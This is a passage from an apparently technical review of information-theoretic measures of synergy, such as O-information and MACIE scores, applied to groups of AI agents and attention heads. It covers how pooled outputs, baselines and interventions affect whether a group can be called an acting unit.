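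Pooled outputs also occur in published data. In the Young Finns data, 18 of the 20 most synergistic triplets included a ratio. One contained the cholesterol in medium-sized HDL particles, the triglycerides in the same particles, and the triglycerides' share of all the lipids there. Gehlen and colleagues took such triplets as proof that Ω detects synergy, but considered them medically irrelevant and removed all ratios, sums and means. The strongest remaining triplet combined omega-3 fatty acids, the triglycerides in small LDL particles, and the estimated degree of unsaturation of the fats. Its Ω was −0.69 bits, or −0.59 after correction. Omega-3 fatty acids are themselves highly unsaturated, so this synergy may still be partly due to arithmetic.

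An analyst can produce the same effect without adding a variable, by keeping only some of the rounds. If three agents each toss a coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and the analyst keeps only the rounds with an even number of 1s, the remaining values form a perfect XOR triplet. A study of the number-guessing game that kept only each group's winning round would have this problem. In those rounds the guesses add up to the target, so any nine guesses and the target determine the tenth, even if the agents guessed at random.

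### Macro signals computed from the members

Macro signals are pooled outputs too, and the group's total error in the guessing game is one example. Measuring how well the present predicts the future doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that each of the three voters repeats its own last vote nine times out of ten and ignores the others, and that the macro signal is the majority verdict:

| About the next verdict, in bits | Value |
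|---|---|
| Information from the current verdict | 0.43 |
| Information from one current vote | 0.12 |
| Information from two current votes | 0.27 |
| Information from all three current votes | 0.46 |
| Ψ, the practical criterion for emergence | 0.07 |
| G₃, the gain of the triplet over its best pair | 0.19 |

Ψ and G₃ are both positive, so the voters meet the practical criterion for emergence, and the triplet appears to add something that no pair provides. Two votes together also carry about 0.03 bits more information than the sum of what they carry separately, so every decomposition without negative atoms will show synergy between them. The synergy is real in that the votes jointly predict the outcome, but it comes from the voting rule and the agents' separate habits, and it would be the same if the agents had no contact with each other.

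Recomputing the macro signal for every surrogate removes the false positive. If the analyst shifts each voter's column by a different number of rounds and takes a new majority vote in each row, the surrogates should have the same G₃ as the original, apart from chance. If the analyst keeps the original verdicts instead, the shifted votes no longer predict them, so G₃ drops to about zero in the surrogates and the unconnected voters look significantly synergistic.

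Trying several targets is a weaker check if all of them are pooled outputs. Riedl and Rosas point out that the language-model experiment used three: the next states of each pair of agents, the group error, and the first principal component, which is a weighted sum that captures as much of the agents' variation as possible. All three are computed from the agents' guesses. An independently recorded outcome, such as whether a customer later reported a bug, would be a more informative target, but it wouldn't settle whether the agents coordinated, since an outside process can also combine the work of agents that never coordinate.

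### How common synergy is in random systems

Even in a long log with no pooled outputs, a negative Ω would be unremarkable if most systems had one. Liardi and colleagues investigated this by drawing systems at random and calculating their average Ω.

For n binary variables, they treated every way of assigning probabilities to the 2ⁿ patterns as equally likely. The average Ω is then about −0.05 bits for three variables, −0.33 for five and −1.6 for ten. For large n it approaches a straight line:

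average Ω ≈ 1.22 − 0.28n bits

The slope is the mean entropy of a coin with a random bias (0.72 bits) minus 1 bit, or about −0.28 bits. Liardi and colleagues prove that the slope stays negative for a wider family of random distributions, because no coin has more than 1 bit of entropy. The average therefore falls without limit as systems grow.

These systems are synergistic for much the same reason that short logs appear synergistic. A random distribution has small irregularities in every subset of its variables. A large group has far more large subsets than pairs, and irregularities in larger subsets lower Ω more.

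Random Gaussian systems gave a similar result. With eight variables, Ω averaged about −6.8 bits, and it took more than a thousand draws to find one system with a positive Ω. But the size of this average depends heavily on how the researchers drew the systems. They generated each covariance matrix as if from only as many observations as variables, which creates strong dependence. With 100 observations instead of eight, their general formula gives an average of only −0.004 bits.

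For three Gaussian variables, Ω is negative in about 63% of the volume of all possible correlation matrices. For three binary magnetic spins that interact only in pairs, the share was 45%. Both figures give every point in a mathematical space the same weight. There is no evidence that real agents are spread evenly over such a space, so neither figure can be read as the probability that three real agents are synergistic.

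Liardi and colleagues note that evolution may favour redundancy because it protects organisms against errors, while some physical systems drift towards critical states that are rich in synergy. They consider it unknown whether large real systems lean towards synergy as strongly as random ones. The brain scans of resting people suggest that at least some don't, since very few randomly sampled sets of regions had a negative Ω. Agents that run on the same language model and read the same inputs may also be mostly redundant. A negative Ω would then be more surprising among them than in a random system, though nobody seems to have measured how common it is.

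### Choosing a baseline

Zero is therefore a poor threshold for detecting coordination. A better baseline is the range of scores that similar agents would produce without the kind of coordination in question. This baseline depends on what the analyst wants to rule out.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a more synergistic score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's rounds shuffled separately | How often each agent takes each action | Some dependence, perhaps only between pairs or over time |
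| Simulated agents that don't interact | The real agents' habits, shared inputs and macro signal | Agents respond to one another, if the simulation is accurate |
| A simulation with pairwise interactions only | Habits, inputs and pairwise links | More than those pairwise links would produce |
| Random systems with the same total information | The total information about the target | An unusual amount of synergy for that total |

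The pairwise baseline is necessary because interactions between pairs can produce synergy by themselves. Sánchez and colleagues built a model to separate this synergy from the effect of a joint interaction. In its simplest version, four nodes influence one another in pairs, and three of them receive random inputs. Two nodes also jointly drive a third through the product of their states, an effect that isn't the sum of two separate influences. Setting the strength of this joint interaction to zero gives the baseline, and the random inputs stay the same at every strength so that nothing else changes. Several measures detected the joint interaction when it was strong enough. Identifying which nodes took part became harder as the number of candidates grew, which is a concern for any search through overlapping groups.

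Even with a good baseline, a real group effect can be hard to detect. *Cross-order induced behaviors in contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (Danovski, Meloni and Starnini, 2026) simulated an infection that spread among 200 nodes through pairs and, in some triplets, through an extra route that required two infected members. Even triplets with only pairwise links had non-zero scores on the higher-order measures, so the researchers compared the distributions of scores for the two kinds of triplet. When infection through pairs was very strong, the distributions were almost the same, and the scores could not be used to identify the triplets with the extra route.

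The share of synergy also changes with the total amount of information, a problem that the last baseline in the table addresses. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, took two correlated sources and a target and added increasing noise to the target. The sources' relationship to the target stayed the same, yet the balance of atoms switched from synergy to redundancy. Dividing each atom by the total information did not prevent this, because synergy grows faster than the total. In random Gaussian systems, unique information dominated when the total was 1 nat, and synergy dominated when it was 3 nats.

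Their solution is to generate many random systems with the same total information as the real one, and to report the share with less synergy than the real one. They tested it on brain recordings of people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. Raw synergy fell under all three drugs, but so did total information. Compared with random systems with the same total, synergy rose. The method also made results from two rival definitions of synergy more similar. For LSD, the correlation between the two estimates of the drug's effect was 0.07 when the researchers divided synergy by total information, and 0.69 when they compared it with the random systems.

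The researchers caution that the random systems must meaningfully resemble the real one. This seriously limits the method for AI agents, because random Gaussian systems have no shared instructions, habits or fixed roles. A team could rank above 95% of them for reasons unrelated to coordination. Simulated agents that follow the same rules without interacting are probably a more useful comparison, though they take more work to build.

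### Models that hide synergy

Baselines guard against finding too much synergy, but some methods find too little. The common Gaussian shortcut, which calculates Ω from pairwise correlations alone, can make both errors. For three independent voters and their verdict, each vote has a correlation of 0.5 with the verdict and zero with the other votes. The shortcut gives an Ω of −0.5 bits, which is exactly correct, but the voting rule creates all of this synergy. For an XOR triplet, such as a team whose third member combines the other two members' bits, the shortcut gives zero and misses the synergy entirely.

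Any model that describes a system through pairs of variables can miss synergy. Liardi and colleagues found that their pairwise models lost synergy, and they found a similar loss with factor analysis, a standard method for analyzing questionnaires that explains many variables through a few hidden factors. In tests on systems of 9 and 30 variables, models with fewer factors lost more synergy, and the loss was greater in the larger system.

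An algorithm can quickly find the best model in which each variable depends directly on at most one other, but such models never have a negative Ω. Analysts who choose this kind of model because it is easier to compute therefore rule out net synergy before looking at the data. Models in which several causes converge on one variable can represent synergy, but finding the best one soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

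A pairwise model that works for a small group may fail for a larger one. Pérez-Reche describes recordings from the retina in which firing rates and pairwise correlations were enough to model about ten neurons. Later studies of larger populations found that such models failed and that higher-order terms were necessary.

*SΩI* estimates Ω for continuous data, such as the internal activity of neural networks, without binning the data or assuming it is Gaussian. It adds noise to the variables and trains a neural network to remove it. The network sometimes receives one noisy variable alone, sometimes all the noisy variables together, and sometimes one noisy variable with clean versions of the others. If the extra variables help remove the noise, the variables depend on one another. The size of the improvement determines TC and S-information, which are then used to calculate Ω.

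For logs of discrete actions, counting joint patterns can detect an XOR rule, but short logs again bias the result. If counting gives a clearly negative Ω for a small group and the Gaussian formula gives zero for the same group, the group either follows an XOR-like rule or has too few rounds. The analyst can then simulate independent agents with the same actions, habits and number of rounds to estimate how often a short log alone would produce a score that low.

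## From a synergistic group to an acting unit

Suppose a group of agents has a clearly negative O-information (Ω) over a long log that contains no pooled outputs, and that it passes the drop-one test. Anyone who concludes that these agents act as a unit relies on three premises:

1. The group shows synergy.
2. The synergy comes from interaction among exactly these members.
3. That interaction sustains what the group does.

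If all three hold, the group meets the definition of an acting unit, because its joint organisation produces and sustains what it does. The information measures test only whether the group shows synergy.

### Group patterns from pairwise rules

In *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022) distinguish mechanism from behaviour to warn that a statistical pattern involving a whole group doesn't require a rule that involves the whole group.

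Their example has three spins, tiny magnets that point up or down, and each spin pushes the other two to point the opposite way. At least one pair must always match, a conflict that physicists call frustration. At low temperatures, the two patterns in which all three spins match rarely occur, and the other six are equally common. Each pair then shares about 0.08 bits, or 0.25 bits over the three pairs, but the total correlation is 0.42 bits. Ω is −0.17 bits.

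No rule in this system acts on all three spins at once. Pérez-Reche adds that the most random distribution with the same pairwise relationships reproduces the system exactly, so the system's connected information is zero.

The example refutes only the narrower claim that synergy requires a joint rule. It doesn't refute the premise about interaction, because the spins do interact. A team of agents that coordinates only through private messages between pairs could still be a unit.

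It is harder to establish that the interaction involves exactly these members. Pérez-Reche describes how leaving out a variable that influences several others can make the rest look like a group with its own joint rule. A scheduler that messages three agents separately could have this effect if the log omits it. Coarse timing can also mislead, because agents that meet in pairs at different times of day may look like one group in a daily log. Even a complete log may not be enough to identify the members, since the strongest group in the five-bit example leaves out the agent that connects the two teams.

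Caprioglio and Berthouze show that synergy can also arise simply because members prefer unlike neighbours. In the smallest version of their model, three members each hold three yes-or-no opinions. Members tend to shift their opinions away from those they mostly agree with and towards those they mostly disagree with, so any two usually end up differing on one or two opinions.

On any one opinion, either all three members agree or one differs from the other two, so either zero or two pairs differ. The three pairs' differences across all opinions must therefore add up to an even number, so the pairs cannot each differ on exactly one opinion. This constraint links the three members even though each pair is only weakly related, and so creates synergy.

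If members instead prefer others like themselves, pairs become identical or exact opposites, and redundancy dominates. Simulations of larger systems showed the same contrast. AI agents told to differ from one another might also produce synergy without a shared plan, although the study did not include any AI agents.

### When a joint rule leaves a trace

Synergy can still be evidence of a joint rule if it is stronger than pairwise rules would produce. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (Robiglio, Neri and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two simulations of 200 nodes. On average, each node had 20 pairwise links and belonged to six triangles with an extra joint rule. In one simulation, the nodes were spins, and the joint rule favoured all three spins in a triangle pointing the same way. In the other, a behaviour spread by contagion, and a node had an extra chance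 of catching it when both other members of one of its triangles already had it.

The researchers scored triplets with total dynamical O-information. For each member of a triplet, this measure sums how much each of the other two alone improves the prediction of that member's next state, beyond what the member's own past provides, and subtracts how much the two improve it together. The total adds the results for all three members, and a negative total indicates synergy.

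All kinds of triplet, including random ones, had negative scores. But as the joint rule became stronger, the triangles that followed it became significantly more synergistic than triangles with only pairwise links. A measure that added up the predictive information between pairs barely distinguished the two kinds of triangle.

The difference disappeared in the spin model once pairwise coupling was strong enough to align the whole system, and it appeared in the contagion model only when the joint rule was strong enough. Stronger pairwise links increased the joint rule's effect on the scores in the spin model but reduced it in the contagion model, so no single threshold would suit both.

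Robiglio and colleagues also knew which triangles followed the joint rule. An analyst with a log of AI agents doesn't know which groups follow a joint rule and couldn't infer it from a negative score alone, because triplets without a joint rule also had negative scores.

### Agents in a shared environment

Agents can also depend on one another statistically because they all respond to the same events. *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* proves that one version of this explanation cannot produce synergy. In the simplest case, each variable is a scaled copy of a shared signal A plus its own independent noise:

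Xₖ = φₖ A + noiseₖ

The signal is Gaussian, and the variables don't interact. Their sensitivity to the signal may change over time, but only in the same proportion for all of them, which the paper calls a common time profile. Under these conditions, Ω is never negative, however many variables there are. If the signal and the noise contribute equally to each variable, Ω is 0.12 bits for three variables and 2.2 bits for ten.

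Synergy therefore rules out this kind of shared environment as a complete explanation of the data, though a shared signal may still be present. If an analyst knows from other evidence that a single Gaussian signal affects every member with the same time profile, synergy shows that the members interact directly.

This exclusion may apply approximately to agents that share a model and a prompt and each estimate the same fluctuating price. But the theorem's assumptions can fail in several ways:

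- Agents with different roles may respond to the same news at different times. The paper shows that different time profiles can produce synergy without interaction.
- Agents may read several independent feeds.
- Their inputs and actions are often discrete, and so not Gaussian.
- The environment may depend on what the agents did earlier. In Riedl's number-guessing game, for example, the feedback depends on the agents' own guesses.

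The paper leaves open whether several environments or a non-Gaussian one can produce synergy, but discrete examples show that shared input can. Suppose three agents read a feed that contains two new random bits every round. One agent posts the first bit, another posts the second, and the third posts whether the two bits differ. The agents form a perfect XOR triplet with an Ω of −1, even though they have no contact with each other.

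The agents don't need different roles. Suppose the feed provides two random numbers, a and b, from 0 to 10. Each agent follows the same instruction to pick its own random number x from that range and post x along with the remainder of ax + b after division by 11. One post reveals almost nothing about another, but two together usually determine a and b, and so constrain the third agent's post. Ω is about −2.5 bits. The instruction is contrived, but it shows that a common model, prompt and input do not guarantee redundancy.

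Copies of a model may also respond differently to the same situation. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents played coordination games with identical copies of themselves and often failed to settle on the same convention. A shared model is therefore weak evidence that agents have the common response the theorem requires.

### Units held together by redundancy

An acting unit also need not be synergistic. Riedl and Rosas state that synergy requires differentiation, because components that are clones or perfectly synchronised can provide only redundant information.

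Suppose three copies of a model run a service together, comparing their states every minute and correcting any copy that has drifted. If all three post the same random bit in each round, Ω is +1. Their interaction keeps them identical and the service running, so they act as a unit, but a search for negative Ω would miss them.

Three unconnected copies with the same input and random seed could leave an identical log, so redundancy neither establishes nor rules out an acting unit.

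Interaction can leave a group redundant even when its members are not copies. In one example from *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior*, three variables shared an environment and had an Ω of 1.29 without interaction. With feedback that pushed one variable in the same direction as the group's total, Ω fell to 0.60 by the end of the simulation but never became negative. With feedback in the opposite direction, Ω was negative only between times 0.82 and 1.03 in a simulation that ran until time 8, with a minimum of −0.021 bits.

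Redundant units are also hard to find by removing one member at a time, because the others can compensate. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that disabling a whole community of attention heads in language models exposed redundant machinery that tests of individual heads had missed. An analyst who suspects that agents back one another up would similarly need to remove several together.

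### What interventions add

Interventions can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same log. An XOR pattern among agents A, B and C could arise because C reads A's and B's bits, because all three read a common feed, or because an analyst kept only the rounds with an even number of 1s. Ω is −1 in all three cases. The next table shows what happens to the pattern when an experimenter replaces A's posts with new coin tosses that the others can see, or blocks all messages between the agents.

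| Source of the XOR pattern | Replace A's posts | Block messages |
|---|---|---|
| C reads A's and B's bits | Remains, because C responds to the new posts | Disappears |
| All three read a common feed | Disappears, because B and C don't respond | Remains |
| The analyst selected the rounds | Remains, because the selection recreates it | Remains |

Resampling one agent's actions in this way tests whether the others respond to that agent. In the five-bit example, this test would show whether E reads C's bit or works out its own bit from A, B and D.

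Blocking a channel can show how much a group's success depends on it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), language-model agents could write to a common store but were not told to collaborate or that others could read it. They succeeded jointly in 49 of 50 simulated worlds in one implementation and 47 of 50 in another. When the researchers gave each agent a private store with an identical interface, joint success fell to 0 of 50 in both.

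This is strong evidence that the shared store made the coordination possible, but it was not enough on its own. Removing an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting reduced one model's joint success from 50 worlds to 1. The study measured joint success, not synergy, so it shows how to test a channel but not whether Ω would have identified the agents that used it.

Even when interaction causes the synergy, the group's work may not depend on that synergy. Suppose A and B each process half of a dataset, and C posts a checksum, a bit that shows whether their latest output bits differ. The three bits form an XOR triplet, and C responds to A and B. But if nobody uses the checksum, removing C ends the synergy without changing the work. The experimenter therefore has to measure the group's work as well as its synergy.

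Replacing a member can be more informative than removing one, because a team that does worse after losing an agent may just have too few workers. A replacement with the same skills but no access to the team's messages keeps the number of workers constant. The experimenter could also give every agent messages recorded in an earlier run. Each agent would still receive the same kind of input, but the agents couldn't adapt to one another, so a drop in performance would suggest that the live exchange matters.

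*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) builds interventions into the decomposition itself, splitting their effects into these three components. It argues that the joint distribution of logged data alone cannot provide causal insight. As with partial information decomposition (PID), the number of possible terms grows too fast for large groups.

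Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, apply a similar idea to trained models. They replace some inputs or components with samples from a reference set and measure how much the model's error changes. A component's contribution depends on which others are intact, so they record its smallest gain, its gain when it is the only one present, and its largest gain:

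unique = smallest gain

redundant = gain alone − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − gain alone

When an output is the XOR of three bits, each bit contributes only through synergy, because it reduces the error only when the other two are present. Standard pairwise scores either give zero here or spread the three-way effect over the pairs. In the language model GPT-2, some attention heads seemed almost irrelevant when tested individually but had synergy with another head. Testing agents one at a time could miss similar synergy between them.

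### Disabling attention heads

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, is the most developed example of using synergy to choose what to disable. They used their ranking of attention heads by pairwise synergy in two experiments.

In one, they disabled heads in order from most to least synergistic and compared the model's next-word probabilities with those of the intact model. Both versions continued the same text, so early differences could not accumulate. Disabling heads in this order changed the probabilities more than disabling them in random order. The result held for four models, though in one of them the researchers disabled specialised subnetworks, called experts, instead of heads.

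In the other experiment, they added random noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on mathematics problems. Noise in the most synergistic heads reduced accuracy the most, and noise in the most redundant heads reduced it the least.

They also tried to improve a model by training only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half improved its performance on mathematics problems more than training the more redundant half or a random half. With supervised training on worked answers, the choice of half made no significant difference.

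These experiments show that the synergy ranking can identify components that matter, which observing a log could not establish. But the synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers, so the effects could come partly from their position. Comparing heads within the same layer would help separate the effect of synergy from that of position.

The results also don't show that the synergistic heads form a unit. The ranking gives each head one score, averaged over all its pairs, and doesn't divide the heads into groups. It reduces each head's activity to a single number, the size of its output, which discards most of the information that output might carry.

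An equivalent experiment on AI agents would be easy to design. Researchers could find candidate groups in one set of logs, disrupt them in new runs, and compare the damage with that from disrupting other groups of the same size. The agents in the comparison groups should be just as important individually. Otherwise a group could appear to be a unit only because it contains the most important agents.

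### Synergy scores based on outcomes

Another approach measures how well a team performs with different members active. Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, proposes this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. An inactive agent follows a baseline policy, such as choosing actions at random. The Synergy Index compares the whole team's outcome, Y(team), with the sum of the outcomes when only one agent is active:

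Synergy Index = [Y(team) − Σ Y(only agent i)] / max{Y(team), Σ Y(only agent i)}

MACIE also gives every pair of agents a score. This takes the loss from replacing both agents and subtracts the losses from replacing each one separately. According to Weinberg, a positive score indicates cooperation and a negative one indicates interference or redundancy. Three simple teams of two agents show that this interpretation can be wrong:

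| Team | Outcome with both active | With one active | With neither | Pair score | Synergy Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Either agent is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Each adds 1 separately | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Synergy Index gives the expected signs, but the pair score reverses them. When both agents are necessary, removing either one causes the full loss, so adding the two separate losses counts it twice. When each agent can replace the other, the loss appears only if both are removed.

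*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) uses a similar convention for attention heads. It calls two heads synergistic if disabling both does more damage than the sum of the damage from disabling each alone. Two heads that back each other up would therefore count as synergistic, so an analyst should check how a score treats simple teams before comparing it with Ω or PID.

The Synergy Index also has two problems. First, it counts the baseline outcome once for every agent. If a team of four scores 10 when all its members follow the baseline policy, and the trained policies add nothing, the index is −0.75 instead of zero. Second, the index can be positive when agents don't interact. Two agents that each supply half of a password without any contact have an index of 1, because the synergy comes from how the task combines their work, as with the majority vote.

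Weinberg tested MACIE on four scenarios with a total of 90 episodes and reports a Synergy Index of up to 0.461 on cooperative tasks. MACIE estimates what would happen without an agent by simulating the change in a causal model learned from the log. This is faster than running the team again, but it can't replace a real intervention because errors in the learned model can produce false synergy or hide real synergy.

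### From detection to prediction

Riedl and Rosas arrange the evidence for a claim of synergy on a five-rung ladder. The table shows what they place on each rung for attention heads and for the language-model agents in the number-guessing game.

| Rung | Attention heads | Guessing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Detect synergy | Pairwise synergy scores | Positive emergence measures |
| Locate it | Middle layers | Pairs of agents, not triplets |
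| Identify its cause | Disabling synergistic or redundant heads | Randomly assigned prompts |
| Control it | Reinforcement learning on synergistic heads | The prompt to think about the other agents |
| Predict it | Untested conjectures | An untested conjecture |

Riedl and Rosas caution that synergy in observed data is not the same as synergy under intervention. They recommend supporting claims about mechanisms by disabling parts of the system, or by testing whether models with larger joint interactions fit the data better.

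The third rung covers several kinds of causal evidence, which don't all support the same conclusion. Randomly assigning prompts can show that they change the measured synergy, but not which agents interact. Disabling heads tests how important they are to the model's work, but not whether their joint organisation causes the effect.

The entries on the fourth rung also show different things. Training synergistic heads improved the model's performance, but this doesn't necessarily show control over how much synergy the model has. For the guessing agents, the prompt made the group's error more predictable but left G₃ near zero.

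The prediction for agents is part of a wider conjecture about theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. Riedl and Rosas expect a language model's synergistic heads to be more active when an input requires this ability, just as they believe theory of mind shifts groups of agents towards synergy. They propose varying how much a task depends on other people's beliefs and measuring synergy inside the model. If synergy in those heads didn't change with the task, the conjecture would fail. This would test a link between individual models and teams, but a prediction about an acting unit would also have to specify which agents belong to it and what the team will stop doing if their connection is cut.
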